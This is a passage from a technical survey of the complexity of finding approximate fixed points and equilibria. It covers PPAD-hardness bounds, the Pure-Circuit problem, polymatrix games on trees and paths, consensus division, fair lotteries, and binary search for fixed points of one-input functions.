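This is true even if every gate must keep its value between 0 and 1. The gates add, subtract or multiply by a constant, then replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Deligkas and colleagues use such gates because they later represent the values as probabilities in a game.

### Every constant below one half

Deligkas and colleagues raise the bound to 0.5 by multiplying the average move by 100 before adding it to the point, then clipping the result to the square. If a colour is missing, the enlarged move exceeds 1 in size in some coordinate, so clipping puts that coordinate at 0 or 1. For example, with 16 samples the average move has size at least 0.414 − 0.177 = 0.237 in some coordinate, which becomes at least 23.7 after the multiplication.

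For any ε below 0.5, we choose a border width w between ε and 0.5. There are two cases in which a colour is missing:

- If the point is in the middle region, both its coordinates are between w and 1 − w, so moving to an edge changes a coordinate by at least w.
- If the point is in the border, the colours send it away from the nearby edge to the opposite one, which changes a coordinate by more than 1/2.

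In both cases F moves the point by more than ε, so we can find a trichromatic square from every weak ε-fixed point. For example, when w = 0.49, F maps (0.2, 0.7) to (1, 0), (0.8, 0.7) to (0, 0), and (0.2, 0.3) to (0.2, 1).

This result is the best possible. Every output of F lies in the unit square, so F cannot move the centre (1/2, 1/2) by more than 1/2 in either coordinate. The centre is therefore always a weak 0.5-fixed point, and an algorithm can output it without reading the circuit. The threshold is the same for more than two inputs, because we can add inputs that the circuit does not use.

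Deligkas and colleagues prove the bound of 0.5 only for circuits whose gates can exceed the range from 0 to 1, but it seems to hold for the restricted gates too. For each coordinate, a circuit can average the sizes of the positive and negative parts of the moves separately. It then subtracts the negative average from the positive one, and the positive from the negative. At least one of the two results is 0, because the gates replace negative values with 0. The circuit multiplies both results by 100, capping them at 1, then adds the first to the coordinate and subtracts the second. The cap doesn't change the final result, because the coordinate is clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and so can't move by more than 1 anyway.

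The proof shows little about strong approximations, which have to be near a true fixed point. All the fixed points of these functions are in the small region in the middle. If w = 0.49, the centre is within 0.01 of every fixed point in each coordinate, so it is a strong 0.01-fixed point, even though finding a weak 0.48-fixed point is PPAD-hard.

### Why searching a grid does not help

A simple way to look for a weak ε-fixed point is to check every point of a fine grid. Suppose F increases distances by at most a factor of s, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. If the grid spacing is h, some grid point is within h/2 of a true fixed point. F then moves this grid point by at most (s + 1)h/2, as shown earlier for strong approximations.

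A spacing of 2ε/(s + 1) is therefore small enough. With two inputs, the grid then has about ((s + 1)/(2ε))² points, which is only 2,500 for s = 9 and ε = 0.1.

The hard functions are far steeper, because they send some points to the left edge and others, only a few grid steps away, to the right edge. The factor s is therefore at least roughly 2ⁿ, and for n = 100 the grid search would check around 10⁶⁰ points. Any hard family of two-input functions has to be very steep, because if s were polynomial in the circuit's size, the grid search would take polynomial time.

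With many inputs, approximate fixed points can be hard to find even for functions that are not very steep. In Mehta's construction with eight grid points along each side, the circuit reads only three digits of each coordinate. Each digit multiplies the steepness by a polynomial factor, and the gates that simulate the colouring circuit don't increase it, so the steepness s is polynomial. But with k inputs, the search needs about ((s + 1)/2ε)ᵏ points, which is exponential in k.

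### Why low-rank games are different

Games of rank 3 encode fixed points of two-input circuits, for which even a weak 0.49-fixed point is hard to find. Yet the algorithm of Kannan and Theobald finds ε-approximate equilibria of games of any fixed rank in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, which makes it a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS). According to Mehta, finding an equilibrium of these games was the first problem with an FPTAS that turned out to be PPAD-hard to solve exactly.

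The two results are compatible because a good approximation to an equilibrium can be useless for finding the fixed point. Recovering the fixed point requires dividing by the probability of the extra action, which can be less than 10⁻³⁰. An approximate equilibrium can replace this probability with 0, which makes the division impossible.

The players have little reason to correct such a change. An approximation error is meaningful only relative to the size of the payoffs, so researchers usually scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. In Mehta's low-rank games, some of the second player's payoffs can exceed 10³⁰, while the extra action earns only 1 when both players choose it. After scaling, that payoff is less than 10⁻³⁰, so the second player can ignore it and still be well within an error of 0.001.

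The FPTAS can find an equilibrium accurate enough to recover the fixed point, but only if ε is around 10⁻³⁰ or less. With three products to guess, this means trying about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The number of digits in ε is polynomial, but the running time grows with 1/ε.

### Approximate equilibria of general games

In the rest of this section, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A list of strategies, one per player, is an ε-approximate equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching.

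Chen and colleagues showed that finding a Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game with n actions is PPAD-hard even if an error of 1/nᶜ is allowed, for any constant c > 0. The problem therefore has no FPTAS unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. This leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed error ε, such as 0.01.

PPAD-hardness is unlikely for a fixed ε in bimatrix games, because there is a method faster than exhaustive search. As *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) recounts, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that some approximate equilibrium has a simple form. They draw about (log n)/ε² actions at random from each player's strategy in an exact equilibrium, and each player then chooses uniformly from the drawn actions, counting repetitions. With positive probability, the payoffs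 of all n actions change so little that the result is an ε-approximate equilibrium.

Trying every possible draw takes n^((log n)/ε²) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than 2ⁿ. If the problem were PPAD-hard for some fixed ε, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

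This method doesn't help much in a polymatrix game with many players and two actions each, because there are still exponentially many combinations of strategies. Aviad Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard, even if each player interacts with only three others. The proof uses generalized circuits, the circuits with loops and approximate gates from the earlier work on bimatrix games. It shows that such an ε exists but doesn't give a useful value for it.

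### Pure-Circuit

Deligkas and Hollender (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, obtained much larger constants by removing the arithmetic from the circuit. In their problem, each node has the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ means that the node has no clear value. The wiring can contain loops. In the version that *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) uses, there are three kinds of gate:

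- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If its input is ⊥, its output can be anything.
- OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. Otherwise, its output can be anything.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs equal it. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

The task is to find values that satisfy every gate. This is PPAD-complete, but without the PURIFY gate it would be trivial, because we could set every node to ⊥.

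For example, suppose that a PURIFY gate has input u and outputs v and w, and a NOT gate has input v and output u. If u were 0, v would also be 0, but then the NOT gate would make u equal to 1. Similarly, u cannot be 1, so it must be ⊥. The value of v must also be ⊥, because otherwise the NOT gate would make u equal to 0 or 1. The PURIFY gate then requires w to be 0 or 1, and either value is allowed.

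The value ⊥ corresponds to a digit that a continuous circuit fails to read, and PURIFY gates serve the same purpose as the samples at nearby points. If we feed each output of a PURIFY gate into another PURIFY gate and repeat this for ten levels, we get 1,024 copies of the original value. At most one node at each level can be ⊥, so at least 1,023 of the copies are 0 or 1. These copies need not agree if the original value was ⊥.

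The gates tolerate large errors because they have to work only when their inputs are clear. To build a NOT gate in a game, we can let player v earn 1 for choosing a different action from player u and 0 for choosing the same one. If u chooses action 0 with certainty, v earns 1 from action 1 and 0 from action 0. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, players use only actions whose payoffs are within ε of the best, so v must choose action 1 with certainty for any ε below 1.

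Deligkas and Hollender proved, by a reduction from Pure-Circuit, that solving generalized circuits is PPAD-hard for every ε below 0.1. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/6. The algorithm doesn't automatically solve the problem for larger ε, because increasing ε loosens the requirements on a gate's output but also widens the range of inputs for which a logical gate has to work.

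Some of the following bounds for games with two actions per player come from Pure-Circuit. In a graphical game, each player's payoff can depend in any way on the neighbours' actions. Polymatrix games are the special case in which a player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each neighbour.

| Two-action games | ε-approximate equilibrium | ε-well-supported equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Polymatrix | PPAD-hard for ε = 1/48 | PPAD-hard for every ε < 1/3 |
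| Graphical | PPAD-hard for every ε < 1/2 | PPAD-hard for every ε < 1 |

Three of these bounds are tight. In graphical games, players reach an approximate equilibrium with ε = 1/2 by choosing each of their two actions with probability 1/2. If the actions earn a and b, switching gains at most |a − b|/2, which is never more than 1/2. Well-supported equilibria with ε = 1 are trivial because any choice of strategies qualifies. Deligkas and Hollender describe their bound for well-supported equilibria of polymatrix games as tight. For approximate equilibria of polymatrix games, a wide gap remains between the hardness bound and the best general algorithm, which works for any number of actions but guarantees only an ε slightly above 1/2.

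### Satisfying most of the players

Another relaxation allows some of the gates to fail. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is that for some constant δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy at least a fraction 1 − δ of the gates in a Pure-Circuit instance. The name comes from the PCP theorem, a similar result for NP.

The original form of the conjecture also requires a quasilinear reduction, one that multiplies an instance's length by at most a power of its logarithm. According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), OpenAI has announced a proof of this form.

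Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed that if the conjecture is true, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies for a two-action polymatrix game in which all but a small constant fraction of the players are within ε of their best payoff. The problem would be hard even though the remaining players could be any distance from their best payoff.

### The best algorithms for two players

For two players, a three-step rule gives a 1/2-approximate equilibrium:

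1. Choose any action i for the first player.
2. Let the second player choose j, a best reply to i.
3. Let k be the first player's best reply to j, and let the first player choose i and k with probability 1/2 each.

The first player chooses a best reply half the time. The second player's action is a best reply to i, which the first player chooses half the time. Each player can therefore gain at most 1/2 on average by switching.

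Better algorithms start by searching for strategies that make the larger of the two players' possible gains small. Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached 0.3393 this way in 2008, and Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3 in 2023. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) improved this to about 0.30954. For symmetric games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* reaches 1 − 1/√2, about 0.2929. All these algorithms run in polynomial time, with an additional error that can be any positive constant.

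The guarantees get worse with more players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best guarantee for three players is about 1/2. A general method turns a guarantee of α for k players into one of 1/(2 − α) for k + 1 players. This gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five, and the guarantee approaches 1 as the number of players grows.

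Deng and colleagues show that this may be unavoidable. They reduce finding a δ-approximate equilibrium of a game G to finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a game with more players, where ε can be any constant below 1, such as 0.99. The number of players depends on δ and ε but not on the number of actions.

In the new game, every player chooses a list containing one action combination from G for each of several rounds. In each round, the rules score the combinations and reduce the total weight of the lists by a fixed factor. A player earns 1 if their list keeps all its weight to the end, and 0 otherwise. After enough rounds little weight is left, so the average payoff is close to 0. But unless the players' average behaviour in some round gives a δ-approximate equilibrium of G, every player has a list that would almost certainly earn them 1. Switching to it would gain more than ε on average,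 so every ε-approximate equilibrium of the new game must give a δ-approximate equilibrium of G.

### A quasi-polynomial lower bound for two players

Rubinstein proved in 2016 that the quasi-polynomial algorithm for bimatrix games is close to the best possible, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD (PPAD-ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ PPAD. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states PPAD-ETH as the assumption that solving End-of-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(M), where M is the length of the complete description of both circuits.

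The tilde means the exponent may be smaller than M by a factor of any fixed power of log M. The hypothesis therefore allows an algorithm that takes time 2^(M/(log M)⁵), but not one that takes 2^(M^0.99).

Under this hypothesis, there is a constant γ > 0 such that finding a γ-approximate equilibrium of an m × m game takes roughly m^(log m) steps. More precisely, for any constants C > 0 and 0 < ξ < 1, no algorithm can find one within m^(C(log m)^(1−ξ)) steps.

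This bound comes from the size of the game. Rubinstein's reduction turns an End-of-Line instance of length M into a game with roughly m = 2^√M actions. Since log m is about √M, solving the instance in 2ᴹ steps corresponds to solving the game in 2^((log m)²) = m^(log m) steps.

The constant γ is small and unspecified, so a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 0.1, for example, would not contradict the theorem. For larger numbers of players, however, Deng and colleagues combine the theorem with their own reduction to get a stronger result. Under PPAD-ETH, for every constant ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time. Other researchers had conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm could find 1/2-approximate equilibria in all graphical games, and this result would rule that out too.

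### What the refutation of ETH changes

The original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses contain at most three literals. It says that for some constant a > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(an) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms take time

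2^O(n log log n/√log n).

PPAD-ETH is a separate assumption, and Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms do not directly contradict it. The algorithms reduce the exponent by less than a factor of log n, which the original formulation of PPAD-ETH already allows. Rubinstein's theorem uses this formulation, so the refutation does not rule out the theorem's assumption.

A much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, such as one that took time 2^(n^0.99), would refute PPAD-ETH, because a formula about as long as the two circuits can express that a string solves End-of-Line. Brunner and colleagues propose basing lower bounds on an older assumption, the 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis that no algorithm of this kind exists. They consider it still plausible. PPAD-ETH implies this hypothesis, but nobody has shown the converse, so PPAD-ETH could be false even if the hypothesis is true.

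Some evidence suggests that the new methods cannot easily be extended that far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) proves that one class of algorithms similar to Anthropic's cannot reach a running time of 2^(n^(1−b)) for any constant b > 0, though other algorithms might. The present algorithms have no practical use. Majdoddin improves Anthropic's algorithm but estimates that even the improved version's proven running time beats the best older algorithms only for formulas with more than about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

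Rubinstein's reduction would remain useful even if PPAD-ETH were false. With the reduction, a polynomial-time algorithm for γ-approximate equilibria would solve End-of-Line in roughly 2^√M steps. Assuming that End-of-Line takes substantially longer than this, for example 2^(M^0.6) steps, is therefore enough to rule out such an algorithm.

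## Which other problems have been proved hard from these circuits?

A reduction from Linear-FIXP circuits to another problem shows that the problem is PPAD-hard. A reduction in the opposite direction shows only that it is in PPAD. This section covers four results:

| Problem | Direction of the reduction | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibria of polymatrix games on trees and paths | From circuits | PPAD-hardness |
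| Dividing a resource into three parts that everyone values equally | From circuits | PPAD-hardness |
| Fair and efficient lotteries | To circuits | Membership in PPAD |
| Equilibria of bimatrix games with index +1 | From circuits | PPADS-hardness |

### Why games on trees looked easy

In a polymatrix game, a graph shows who plays against whom. The older hardness proofs use graphs with cycles. Games on trees, which have no cycles, seemed likely to have a fast algorithm because many hard graph problems become easy on trees. The usual method works from the leaves to the root, summarizing each branch along the way.

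If every player has two actions, a strategy is a single probability. For a player v with parent w, the summary is the set of pairs (v's probability, w's probability) that allow everyone in v's branch to play a best reply. This set is simple if v is a leaf. As w's probability passes a threshold, v's best reply may switch from one action to the other, and at the threshold v can play anything. But combining the sets of a player's several children can make the number of pieces grow exponentially.

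In 2001, Littman, Kearns and Singh claimed that their algorithm, which keeps only part of each set, finds one equilibrium in polynomial time. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg showed in 2006 that its output is not always an equilibrium, and that the natural fix takes exponential time.

Elkind and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for two-action games on paths, where the sets stay small. Ortiz and Irfan later gave an FPTAS for games on trees with any constant number of actions. But Elkind and colleagues also proved PPAD-hardness for graphs that have cycles but are still fairly close to paths (pathwidth at most four).

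Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-hard on trees, even if every player has at most 20 actions, and on paths, even if every player has at most 400. Both problems are PPAD-complete, because finding an exact equilibrium of any polymatrix game is in PPAD.

### Packing many bits into one number

Their proof turns a two-input circuit into a game in which each player represents a whole layer of the circuit. The number of actions therefore depends on the circuit's width, which is the largest number of gates in a layer. Mehta's circuit is too wide for this because it holds all 2n binary digits of a point's coordinates at once.

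Deligkas and colleagues avoid this with an idea from Elkind and colleagues. They store the bits b₁, b₂, …, b_K in the single number

x = b₁/2 + b₂/4 + … + b_K/2ᴷ.

For example, the bits 1, 0, 1 become 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. To read the first bit, the circuit computes

b = min(1, L·max(0, x − (1/2 − 1/L))),

where L is at least 2ᴷ. It then replaces x with 2(x − b/2), which removes the first bit and moves the others up. With three bits we can take L = 8, so the circuit subtracts 0.375 and multiplies by 8:

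| x | 8(x − 0.375) | Bit after clipping | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The published program subtracts exactly 1/2, so it would read 0.5 as 0 and lose the last bit in this example. Lowering the threshold by 1/L fixes this with no other changes to the method.

Reading the bits destroys the number, so the circuit works on a copy. To compute "b₁ or b₂", it reads through the copy, adds the two bits, and caps the sum at 1. It can then store the result as a fourth bit by adding a sixteenth of it to x. In the example, the result is 1, and x becomes 0.6875, which represents 1, 0, 1, 1. To compute "not", the circuit subtracts the bit from 1.

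The circuit can simulate the whole colouring circuit this way, adding one bit for each gate. With n = 100 and 10,000 gates, x has 10,200 bits.

### A circuit of width eight

Deligkas and colleagues write the computation as a program that can overwrite its variables. A variable is live if it holds a value that a later step uses. A program with at most w live variables at any time becomes a circuit of width w. Each step becomes a layer in which one gate performs the operation and the others copy the remaining variables by multiplying them by 1.

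The full program processes the samples in Mehta's construction one at a time instead of all together. It first copies the two inputs to the two outputs. Then, for each sample, it moves the inputs a small step along the diagonal, packs their digits into x, simulates the colouring circuit and adds that sample's share of the average move to the outputs.

At most eight variables are live at once: two inputs, two outputs, x and three for intermediate results. The circuit is therefore narrow, but it is very deep because each logic gate requires several passes through all the bits of x. Its depth grows roughly with the square of the colouring circuit's size.

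At a poorly positioned sample, x may not represent bits. But every gate keeps its value between 0 and 1, so the move that the sample contributes is arbitrary but limited in size. The averaging argument already allows for such moves, so the two-input problem is still PPAD-hard at width eight, with the same constant errors as before.

### One player for each layer

The game has to feed the circuit's outputs back into its inputs. A direct connection between the last layer and the first would create a cycle in the graph, so Deligkas and colleagues add two values to each layer to copy the outputs back one layer at a time. This works because all the equilibrium conditions hold at once, so neighbouring players can pass values in both directions.

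Each layer now has ten values. Deligkas and colleagues divide them all by 10, so that they lie between 0 and 0.1, and use three kinds of players:

- A variable player for each layer has a pair of actions, "on" and "off", for each of the ten values. The probability of "on" represents the value.
- A constraint player between each two consecutive layers enforces the gates that connect them.
- A mix player attached to each of these players makes them choose each of their ten pairs with total probability exactly 0.1.

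If both players choose the same pair, the mix player wins a large amount M from the other player, as in the large version of matching pennies in Chen and colleagues' two-player game. This works if M is more than 40 times the largest payoff in the rest of the game.

An addition gate also works as in that game, with the constraint player as the second player. If the inputs are 0.3 and 0.4, the constraint player's first action for this gate earns 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, and the second action earns the probability that the variable player chooses "on" for the gate's output. In equilibrium this probability must be 0.07. If the sum is more than 0.1, the probability is capped at 0.1.

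Other gates differ only in the payoff of the constraint player's first action. In any equilibrium, all the gates are correct and the outputs equal the inputs, so multiplying the two input probabilities by 10 gives a fixed point.

The variable and constraint players form a path, with one mix player attached to each, so the graph is a tree. The variable and constraint players each have ten pairs of actions, which gives the bound of 20.

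### From a tree to a path

The last step removes the hanging players. The players on the path are v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and mᵢ is the mix player attached to vᵢ. A new player Tᵢ takes over the roles of both vᵢ and mᵢ₊₁. Each action of Tᵢ is a pair, with one action for each role, so Tᵢ has at most 20 × 20 = 400 actions.

The pairing is shifted because vᵢ and its own mix player mᵢ play against each other, and a single player cannot play against itself. With the shift, vᵢ belongs to Tᵢ and mᵢ to Tᵢ₋₁, so their game is between neighbours on the new path, as are the games between vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁.

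The payoff of Tᵢ is the sum of its two roles' payoffs, and neither role's payoff depends on what Tᵢ does in the other. A pair of actions is therefore a best reply exactly when each action is a best reply in its own role. We can then turn any equilibrium on the path into an equilibrium on the tree by treating each role separately. This conversion works for any polymatrix game whose graph is a path with single players attached.

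The following cases remain open in the work of Deligkas and colleagues:

| Graph | Actions per player | Finding an exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 2 | Polynomial time |
| Path | 3 to 399 | Open |
| Path | 400 or more | PPAD-complete |
| Tree | 2 to 19 | Open |
| Tree | 20 or more | PPAD-complete |

The hardness result is compatible with the FPTAS for trees for the same reason as in low-rank games. Reading packed bits requires payoffs as large as L, which is at least 2ᴷ, so an approximate equilibrium can violate many of the conditions that enforce the gates.

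### Consensus halving

In consensus halving, n agents share a resource, represented by the interval from 0 to 1. The task is to cut it in at most n places and label each piece + or − so that every agent assigns the same total value to the + pieces as to the − pieces. With one agent, a single cut at the point that halves the agent's value is enough. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem guarantees a solution for any number of agents.

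Consensus halving is complete for PPA, a class that contains PPAD and is defined using undirected paths instead of directed ones. A reduction from Linear-FIXP circuits would prove only PPAD-hardness, which is weaker unless the two classes are equal. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues therefore reduce from a PPA-complete problem of finding two neighbouring grid points with opposite labels. They prove PPA-hardness for a polynomially small error, even when each agent values only two blocks of the interval, at the same rate in both.

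Their method still resembles the circuit constructions. A stretch of length 1 represents a number, equal to the length labelled + minus the length labelled −. To multiply by −1, they add an agent who values an input stretch and an output stretch equally. If three quarters of the input is labelled +, it represents 1/2. The agent needs equal amounts of both labels overall, so three quarters of the output must be labelled −, which represents −1/2.

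### Division into three equal parts

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues used truncated two-input circuits to prove that a related problem is PPAD-hard if the permitted error is exponentially small. In this problem, the agents divide the interval into three parts A, B and C with at most 2n cuts. This was the first hardness result for consensus division into more than two parts.

Each agent has its own output stretch, numbered from 0 to 9. Three heavy blocks, from 1 to 2, 4 to 5 and 7 to 8, contain 90% of the agent's value. With fewer than two cuts in the stretch, some part would get at least 45% of the value, which is more than a third. Each stretch therefore needs at least two cuts, and since there are only 2n cuts in total, each gets exactly two.

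The rest of the stretch has length 6. The stretch validly represents a number if part C gets exactly 2 of this length, and the number is then half the difference between the lengths that A and B get. If the parts appear in the order A, B, C, the second cut is at 6, and a first cut at position p between 2 and 4 represents p − 3, so a cut at 3.5 represents 0.5. Truncated gates suit the problem because the heavy blocks on either side stop the cut from moving much further, which truncates the value to the range from −1 to 1.

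As before, an agent who values input and output stretches at suitable rates enforces each gate. However, these gates work only if C gets exactly a third of the relevant length in every input, and the order of the parts can differ from one stretch to the next. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues solve this as follows:

1. They place the stretches for the circuit's two outputs next to each other. We can name the parts so that their order in the first stretch is A, B, C. There is no cut between the two stretches, so the second one starts with C.
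2. This fixes the position of C in both stretches. For each, they add an agent whose value there lies partly in a piece that must belong to C, so that C always gets exactly a third of it.
3. These agents send the outputs back to the inputs. Because of how their values are placed, the inputs always represent numbers validly, even if the outputs do not.
4. The gates turn valid inputs into valid outputs, so both outputs are valid after all. They then equal the inputs, which gives a fixed point.

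We couldn't tell whether a third output stretch would start with A or B, so the proof relies on Mehta's theorem that two inputs are enough. A linear program then extends the result from exact solutions to solutions with exponentially small error, as in Etessami and Yannakakis's proof.

This is only a hardness result, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues do not expect the problem to be PPAD-complete. They later showed that it is in PPA-3, a class based on counting modulo 3 instead of modulo 2.

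### Fair and efficient lotteries

If two people both want a single indivisible item, giving it to either one leaves the other envious, but a coin toss gives them equal chances. A lottery is envy-free if no agent would rather have another agent's chances. It is Pareto-optimal if no other lottery would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Cole and Tao proved in 2021 that a lottery with both properties always exists.

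*On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* proves that finding such a lottery exactly is in PPAD. The proof reduces the lottery problem to a problem about Linear-FIXP circuits, so it doesn't show that the lottery problem is hard.

The proof gives each agent i a positive weight wᵢ. A lottery is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes the weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities for some choice of positive weights, so the remaining task is to find weights that also prevent envy. The circuit takes a lottery and a list of weights as input and uses linear-OPT-gates, which solve optimization problems at fixed points, to do two things:

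- Given the weights, it outputs a lottery that maximizes the weighted sum.
- Given the lottery, it outputs weights such that w_h ≤ ρ·w_l whenever agent l envies agent h.

The constant ρ is so small that if w_h ≤ ρ·w_l, exchanging bundles to satisfy l would always increase the weighted sum, even though h loses. In that case, l does not envy h under a lottery that maximizes the sum. It follows that l cannot envy h at a fixed point, because the second condition would then give w_h ≤ ρ·w_l, which rules out the envy.

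Suitable weights always exist at a fixed point. If agents envied each other in a circle, they could all gain by passing their chances around it, so a Pareto-optimal lottery has no such circle. We can then give each agent a weight proportional to ρᵈ, where d is the length of the longest chain of envy leading to that agent.

In the one-item example, suppose both people value the item at 1, so ρ = 1/2. If the first person gets it with probability above 1/2, the second is envious, so the first person's weight must be at most half the second's. But with these weights, the sum is largest when the second person always gets the item. The only fixed point gives each person the item with probability 1/2 and has equal weights.

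For any constant number of agents, a polynomial-time algorithm finds such a lottery. Deciding whether there is one whose total expected utility is at least a given amount is NP-complete, but this does not show that finding one without that requirement is hard.

The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism gives agents artificial money to buy chances of receiving goods. Its exact equilibria can all be irrational, even with four agents and four goods, so the exact problem cannot be in PPAD. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, the approximate problem is PPAD-complete. The exact problem is in FIXP, but it is not known whether it is FIXP-hard.

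### Equilibria of index +1

Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding an exact equilibrium of index +1 is PPADS-complete for bimatrix games with rational payoffs and no accidental ties. Their proof of hardness is the most important recent reduction through Linear-FIXP. PPADS contains PPAD, so this problem may be harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

The hardness proof follows Mehta's in turning a directed graph into a two-input circuit, then a linear complementarity problem, and finally an imitation game. But here every equilibrium of index +1 must lead to a node with no outgoing edge, so each step has to preserve which end of a path is the start and which is the finish. Mehta's circuit does not control the number of fixed points or their indices closely enough for this.

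Kontogiannis and colleagues therefore return to the natural interpolation over triangles, which Mehta's averaging had replaced, and construct a polynomial-size circuit that computes it exactly. The resulting function has one fixed point, at the centre of a triangle, for each end of a path except the known one.

The index of such a fixed point is the sign of the determinant of I − D, where I is the identity matrix and D is the matrix of the function's slopes at that point. In one dimension, the index is +1 if the graph crosses the diagonal from above to below and −1 if from below to above. In the construction, the index is +1 where a path stops and −1 where one starts.

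The two inputs of every max gate also differ at each fixed point, so small changes in the circuit's inputs do not affect which of the two the gate selects. Kontogiannis and colleagues can therefore follow the determinant's sign through the remaining steps. They also perturb the payoffs slightly to remove all accidental ties from the final game.

If no node other than the known one counts as both a start and a stop, the game's equilibria correspond one-to-one to the unknown ends. This answers a question Chen and colleagues raised in 2009. Ghosh, Goldberg and Hollender had already proved the correspondence independently.

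The theorem also applies to sustainable equilibria. An equilibrium is sustainable if we can make it the game's only equilibrium by adding strategies that are inferior replies to it. In games without accidental ties, the sustainable equilibria are exactly those of index +1, so finding one is also PPADS-complete.

### Min-max optimization and team games

Recent hardness proofs for min-max optimization often start from other problems instead of Linear-FIXP circuits. In min-max optimization, one side chooses x to minimize f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximize it. The task is usually to find an approximate stationary point, where neither side can improve its result much to first order.

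*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) starts from Pure-Circuit and a linear variational inequality. In the variational inequality problem, a linear function pushes each coordinate of a point in a cube up or down, and the task is to find a point where no coordinate can move much further in the direction of its push. Exact solutions are fixed points of a piecewise-linear function, so the problem is closely related to Linear-FIXP. But *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) notes that the problem is PPAD-complete even when a constant error is allowed, which makes it a better starting point for approximate problems than a circuit that needs exact arithmetic.

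*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses the same two starting problems. It proves that for any ε < n⁻³⁹, where n is a size parameter, finding an ε-approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete even when f is multilinear of degree 3, meaning that each term of f is a constant times a product of at most three different variables. The proof does not extend to zero-sum games between two teams of two players.

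*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that it is PPAD-complete to find a symmetric equilibrium with error 1/nᶜ, for some constant c > 0, in symmetric zero-sum polymatrix games between two teams of three players.

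## Which piecewise-linear functions have fixed points that are easier to find?

A fixed point of a function F is easy to find if we can evaluate F at one point and learn where to look next. When F has one input variable, the sign of F(x) − x gives the direction to search. With more variables, F needs an additional property, such as bringing points closer together.

### Binary search with one input

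A circuit with one input computes a function F from [0, 1] to itself. F(0) cannot be below 0 and F(1) cannot be above 1, so F(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. The algorithm keeps an interval [a, b] whose ends have these signs:

1. Start with a = 0 and b = 1.
2. Evaluate F at the midpoint m. If F(m) ≥ m, replace a with m. Otherwise, replace b with m.
3. Repeat step 2 until the interval is short enough, then run the linear program of Etessami and Yannakakis on the linear piece containing a.

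F(x) − x is continuous, so the interval always contains a fixed point. After polynomially many halvings, *a* is close enough to a fixed point for the linear program to work.

For example, let F(x) = max(1 − 2x, x/2). At the midpoints 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, F(x) − x is −1/4, 1/4 and −1/8, so F has a fixed point between 1/4 and 3/8. Both ends of this interval lie on the piece where F(x) = 1 − 2x, so solving 1 − 2x = x gives the exact fixed point, 1/3. Halving alone would never reach 1/3, because it has no finite binary expansion.

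The algorithm for rank-1 games searches for its parameter λ in much the same way.

With two inputs, we would have to cut a square in half along a line, and the value of F at one point of the line doesn't tell us which half contains a fixed point. In the grid colouring problem, we could decide by counting the doors (edges between colours 1 and 2) around one half. If more doors lead in than out, some walk must end inside. But this means checking all 2ⁿ points on the dividing line, which is fewer than the 4ⁿ points of the grid but still about 10³⁰ evaluations for n = 100.

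### Contraction maps

Let |x − y| be the largest difference between x and y in any coordinate. F is a contraction if there is a number γ > 0 such that, for all x and y,

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ (1 − γ)|x − y|.

A contraction F with factor 1 − γ has only one fixed point, because F would have to bring two fixed points closer together while leaving both in place. Weak approximations are also more useful than usual, because every weak ε-fixed point lies within ε/γ of the true one (Soleymani and Farina, 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*).

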